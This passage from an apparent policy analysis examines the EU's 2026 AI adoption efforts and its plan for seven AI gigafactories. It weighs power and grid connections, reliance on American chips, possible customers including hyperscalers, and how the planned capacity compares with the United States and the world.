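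In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Danish executive who once co-led the software company SAP. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September he told the commissioners to concentrate on using AI to raise productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models. He was due to deliver a report in March 2027 but presented a blueprint on 30 November because he thought AI was moving too fast to wait. He thinks Europe is far behind in developing AI but can still gain a great deal from using it if it acts within 12 to 18 months, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). The blueprint names six priority sectors, including health and transport. It has no legal force, according to The News International's *EU unveils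 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026).

Skills depend even more on national governments, which run schools and most adult training. In November the Council called on them to teach citizens to use AI effectively and responsibly, according to EUbusiness' *EU calls on states to equip citizens for the age of AI* (2026).

### Does this kind of support work?

Critics doubt that the EU's Apply AI strategy will get firms and public bodies to use AI. Euronews' *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?* (2026) describes the risk of "AI-washing", in which applicants present projects as AI innovation to win funding and then deliver little, as happened with earlier EU-backed schemes. Apply AI offers weak protection against this because its targets, like the Action Plan's, are mostly launch dates. It sets no figure for how many firms should use AI and leaves the choice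 of indicators to an AI Observatory, due by mid-2026. The only numerical target it plans to set later is for AI investment, which measures spending rather than use.

The number of instruments is a problem too. The metal-parts firm might deal with a hub, an AI factory, a data-sharing body, a help desk and a training academy, and a firm of that size rarely has anyone with time for all five. The Commission wants firms to reach the other services mainly through the hubs, which is sensible if the hubs' advisers know those services well. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups in the EU, backed the strategy in its paper *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) but asked for "swift, concrete action", especially for smaller firms.

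There is some evidence that adoption is worth pursuing. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that higher AI use goes together with higher output per worker, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. The metal-parts firm's cameras would be an example of image recognition. The study's statistical method removes differences that stay constant over time, but it can't rule out that firms doing well simply have more money to spend on AI. The study also doesn't show whether a hub or a training course leads a firm to adopt AI in the first place.

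There is little evidence on whether the hubs increase AI use. The Commission supports its case for them by citing their number and regional coverage, and does not compare firms that used them with similar firms that did not. AI use is eight times as high in Denmark as in Romania despite the hubs' wide coverage, but the two countries started from very different levels and the gap might be larger without the hubs.

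The recent growth in AI use doesn't show whether Apply AI is working either. Statistical offices survey firms mostly in the first half of the year, so the jump to 20% of firms in 2025 came before the Commission adopted Apply AI. Finland and Latvia have since reported further large rises for 2026, but only 11 of the 38 flagship actions were due to begin by the end of March 2026.

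## Are there enough power, chips and customers, and is the plan large enough?

EuroHPC can choose seven winners and still end up with few working gigafactories, because each consortium has to find its own electricity, chips and customers. Critics also doubt that seven sites of the planned size would do much to close the gap with the United States.

### Power

At full size, a medium site should have an IT load of 120 megawatts and a large one 150 megawatts. All seven sites together would have a load of 930 megawatts, or use about 8 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if they ran constantly at full load. The EU uses roughly 2,500 TWh of electricity a year, so the gigafactories would add about 0.3%. Europe can generate that much, but grid operators have to deliver it to a few specific sites on time.

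EuroHPC expects 85–90% of a site's grid capacity to be available for computing, so a large site needs a connection of about 170 megawatts. Before connecting such a customer, the grid operator has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to reinforce them. The think tank CERRE (2025) warned that connection queues and permitting delays could hold back data centres unless the EU changed its approach to them. In *Grids for data centres* (2025), the energy think tank Ember put the average wait for a connection at seven to ten years in Europe's main data centre hubs, such as Frankfurt and Dublin.

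A winning consortium has 18 months to open, so it practically needs a grid connection before it bids. EuroHPC asks for agreements with the grid operator that cover the full load, and for studies of any grid reinforcements. Power supply counts for 8 of the 100 technical points, and a bid that scores fewer than 5 is eliminated. Above that minimum, power supply makes little difference, because going from 5 points to 8 adds only 0.6 points to the final score.

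The first phase is much easier to power. EuroHPC expects medium sites to need 15–30 megawatts at first and large ones 20–50, or 120–270 megawatts in total for all seven. It also accepts a lower load at full size if the bidder can justify it, for instance with more efficient chips.

Electricity is also expensive in Europe. Draghi's 2024 report found that EU companies paid two to three times as much as American ones. But for a gigafactory, the price matters less than how soon it can connect to the grid. A large site at full load uses about 1.3 TWh a year, which costs about €130 million at an assumed €100 per megawatt-hour. A €5 billion facility written off over five years costs €1 billion a year. Halving the electricity price would therefore cut the combined cost by about 6%. Leaving finished equipment idle for a year for lack of a connection would cost far more than that saving.

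Power supply varies by region, and the known bidders have chosen their locations accordingly. Sweden and Finland have plenty of low-carbon power, and the Nordic-Baltic consortium would spread its load over four countries. The French consortium includes the power company EDF. The Portugal Brief reports that Sines also has the necessary power. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors there worry most about bureaucracy.

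### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed a law against these delays on 3 June 2026. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to address both the EU's lack of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers, as the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains. Tripling data centre capacity, the target from the Action Plan, would take about €200 billion of mostly private investment, according to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026). (This is an estimate for data centres alone, not InvestAI's €200 billion.)

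Under the proposal, data centres would get permits through a simpler procedure, and those that meet sustainability criteria would get priority for grid connections. Priority does not add grid capacity, so other customers may have to wait longer. Alex Cordovil, an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro, thinks that less paperwork helps but "won't conjure megawatts" where the grid connection is the real constraint, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*.

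A separate agreement may do more to ease that constraint. Mishra (2026) reports in *EU Council and Parliament to speed up energy project permits* that the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed in November 2026 to speed up permits for electricity grids, renewable energy and storage. Grid operators would still need time to build the lines.

Faster permits could also provoke resistance. Between January and March 2026, local opponents in the United States blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, together worth about $130 billion, according to AI Policy Bulletin (2026). Its contributor Salvatore d'Ambrosio wants the law to give towns a say, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. Environmental safeguards may remain weak, since a leaked draft described in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) would leave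 new commitments voluntary.

The proposed rules on foreign providers are also controversial. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, calls the sovereignty standards "impossible" to meet. Nscale, which is part of the Nordic-Baltic consortium, also belongs to the association.

In mid-November 2026 the Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating the law. It will probably come too late to help with the first phase of the gigafactories, since consortia that sign in 2027 must open by 2028 or early 2029. It could help the gigafactories expand later.

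### Chips

The gigafactories will depend on American chips. EuroHPC's conversion table for bidders covers eleven accelerator models, eight from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google. Bidders may offer others, but the table includes no European models. A consortium that chose AMD or Google would depend less on Nvidia but would still rely on an American supplier.

This dependence matters because the US government controls exports of advanced chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many accelerators most countries could buy. It exempted ten EU members, including Germany and France, but not the other 17, among them Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. In a joint statement that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI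 chips. The United States therefore has a commercial interest in selling, but another change in export policy could quickly affect a site planned years ahead.

A ban on new chip exports would threaten a gigafactory's expansion and replacement plans more than its installed chips, which would normally keep running. A consortium that opens with a few thousand accelerators needs many more for phase 2, and it will want to replace the first ones after several years. EuroHPC asks bidders how they would deal with export controls, price swings and dependence on a single supplier. It also wants letters of intent from chip makers, which can show that a supplier is willing to deliver but cannot bind the US government. Together, the answers and letters count for 8 of the 100 technical points, the same as power supply.

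Europe has chip designers, but their best-known products do different jobs from the accelerators used to train large AI models. The French company SiPearl developed Rhea1, a general-purpose processor, with EU support. Rhea1 can work alongside accelerators but does not replace them. Axelera, a Dutch company, built its first AI chips to run finished models in devices such as cameras, where low power use matters more than the ability to train a large model. EuroHPC's own supercomputers also use American accelerators. JUPITER has Nvidia's, and Alice Recoque, due in 2027, is to have AMD's.

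EuroHPC therefore only encourages bidders to consider European hardware by phase 2, and leaves them to judge whether the chips are mature enough. It is firmer about software. Bidders should plan to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software running within four years of the site's opening. For a site that opens in September 2028, that means by September 2032, a year before the phase 1 payments end.

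This order is reasonable, because a gigafactory with slow chips would struggle to find customers. European software and staff can also protect data and keep daily operations under European control, whoever made the chips. But that doesn't make the EU independent in computing, and gigafactories will create a market for European accelerators only if somebody develops competitive ones. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, points out that although the aim is to train advanced models without depending on the United States, "the chips will still come from America".

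### Customers

The public purchases cover only a small part of what a gigafactory can produce. At an illustrative price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the seven sites' minimum capacity in phase 1 would be worth about €3.9 billion a year. The EU and the participating states have firmly committed €2 billion over five years, or €0.4 billion a year. To fill the sites, other customers would have to spend about €3.5 billion a year, nearly a quarter of the venture capital that Europe's AI companies raised in 2025. At the minimum size for phase 2, a single year's capacity would be worth €10.5 billion, more than all the public money planned for both phases.

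In September 2026, Open Future argued that the customers large enough to make the sites viable will probably include the American hyperscalers, whose dominance the plan is supposed to reduce. The Commission's assessment of the Cloud and AI Development Act, which Open Future cites, found that data centre operators in Europe already often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts let them recover their investment faster.

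EuroHPC's rules allow the same arrangement in a gigafactory. Bidders have to show that customers are interested, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, but the customers do not have to be European. EuroHPC lists hyperscalers as possible anchor customers. They may run their rented capacity themselves, and their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". If Microsoft rented half of a site, it could sell computing time there as part of its own cloud, under its own rules for data. The operator would still have to screen the end users and protect the underlying facility against leaks and unauthorised access.

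A gigafactory may begin with a few large customers, but its bid should include a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" to serve more of Europe's AI companies, researchers and industry. Each bidder proposes its own timetable. The public governance body monitors who uses the site and can suggest further measures. This gives the EU some influence, but a long lease signed at the start could leave little capacity for European customers who arrive later.

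There is a good argument for accepting the hyperscalers as tenants. Their rent could persuade lenders to finance a site that European demand alone would not support. The site would be in the EU under a European-controlled coordinator, and its operator could rent the space to European firms once they needed it. But the arrangement serves the plan's purpose only if the European share of customers grows.

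Evidence on future demand is mixed. The proposals the Commission received in 2025 came from groups interested in building gigafactories, so they are weak evidence of how many firms would rent them. AI use among European firms is rising fast, but many need only a ready-made service. The think tank interface judged the first AI factories too small to boost commercial AI across the EU, which suggests there is room for something larger. Consultants also examined existing capacity and future needs for the Commission, which published their *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* in August 2026. But customers for cloud and AI services can choose an ordinary data centre instead of a gigafactory, and many will do so if it is cheaper or already has the software they use.

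Open Future also objects that by building very large centres before the demand exists, the EU is betting that European AI will develop in a way that needs them. If firms instead turn to small, specialised models, customers from elsewhere could end up using much of the capacity.

### Scale

In 2025 the Commission spoke of about 100,000 chips of the latest generation at each gigafactory. EuroHPC now counts H100-equivalents, so a site with newer chips needs far fewer of them. EuroHPC rates each accelerator in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system at 4.55 H100-equivalents. A large site can therefore reach its final minimum with about 22,000 of them:

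100,000 ÷ 4.55 ≈ 21,980 accelerators

With Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72, rated at 7.26, it would need fewer than 14,000 accelerators. Each rack holds 72, so 192 racks would be enough. A medium site could open phase 1 with 48 racks.

Counting computing capacity instead of chips is fairer to bidders, who may choose different chips. But a fixed minimum becomes easier to reach with each new chip generation. Today, the 2025 wording would imply a gigafactory with 100,000 Vera Rubin accelerators, equivalent to 726,000 H100s. That is more than the final minimum for all seven sites together. Even 100,000 of Nvidia's B200, a leading chip in early 2025, would have been equivalent to 320,000 H100s.

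The seven sites would still be a large addition for Europe. They would start with at least nine times the capacity of the JUPITER supercomputer and grow to 25 times. JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But that ranking covers only machines whose owners submit results, and it uses a scientific benchmark, so it is a poor guide to Europe's position in commercial AI.

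The plan compares less well with construction in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, forecast in late 2025 that several American sites would each reach about one gigawatt during 2026. A site that size uses roughly as much power as all seven gigafactories would at full size. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world's total AI capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

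| Facility or group | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| JUPITER | About 24,000 |
| Seven gigafactories, minimum in phase 1 | 220,000 |
| Seven gigafactories, minimum in phase 2 | 600,000 |
| One site with 100,000 Vera Rubin accelerators | 726,000 |
| World, early 2026 | More than 15 million |

Epoch AI converts chips somewhat differently from EuroHPC, so the last row is only roughly comparable. On these numbers, the gigafactories' final minimum capacity equals at most 4% of the world's capacity in early 2026. Their share will be smaller by the time they open, because companies elsewhere keep adding capacity.

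The consortia may build more than the minimum. If all seven used their combined 930 megawatts in full, and their chips were as efficient as EuroHPC's lowest power estimates for phase 1 imply, they could run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. But EuroHPC gives no extra points above 100,000 H100-equivalents at a medium site or 200,000 at a large one, and no extra money for exceeding the minimum. Whether a consortium builds more than the minimum depends on its customers and lenders.

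European leaders describe much larger needs. In Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The €30 billion for gigafactories is 6% of that, though the larger sum is for more than computing centres. Snabe's blueprint proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). At the world's early-2026 capacity, 15% would be about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, almost four times the seven sites' final minimum, and the target would rise as the world built more. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from other data centres.

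Not everyone needs to match the largest American sites, however. Adapting an existing model takes a small fraction of the computing power that training one from scratch does, and a small language model can run on an ordinary computer, as the European Parliament notes. Many research projects also need only modest computing power. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open model of 2024. A large gigafactory with the phase 1 minimum could supply that in about a month. The public buyers' share of the site, about 4,600 H100-equivalents at the illustrative price, would take roughly nine months.

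The seven sites could therefore help universities, public bodies and firms that adapt models a great deal. But these users can share many smaller centres and don't need 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, which weakens the case for gigafactories. Running a popular model for millions of people takes a lot of capacity, but operators can spread that over several sites too. The clearest reason to concentrate so much computing power is to train the largest models. The Commission has in mind models with several hundred times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, and the required minimum looks small for training them.
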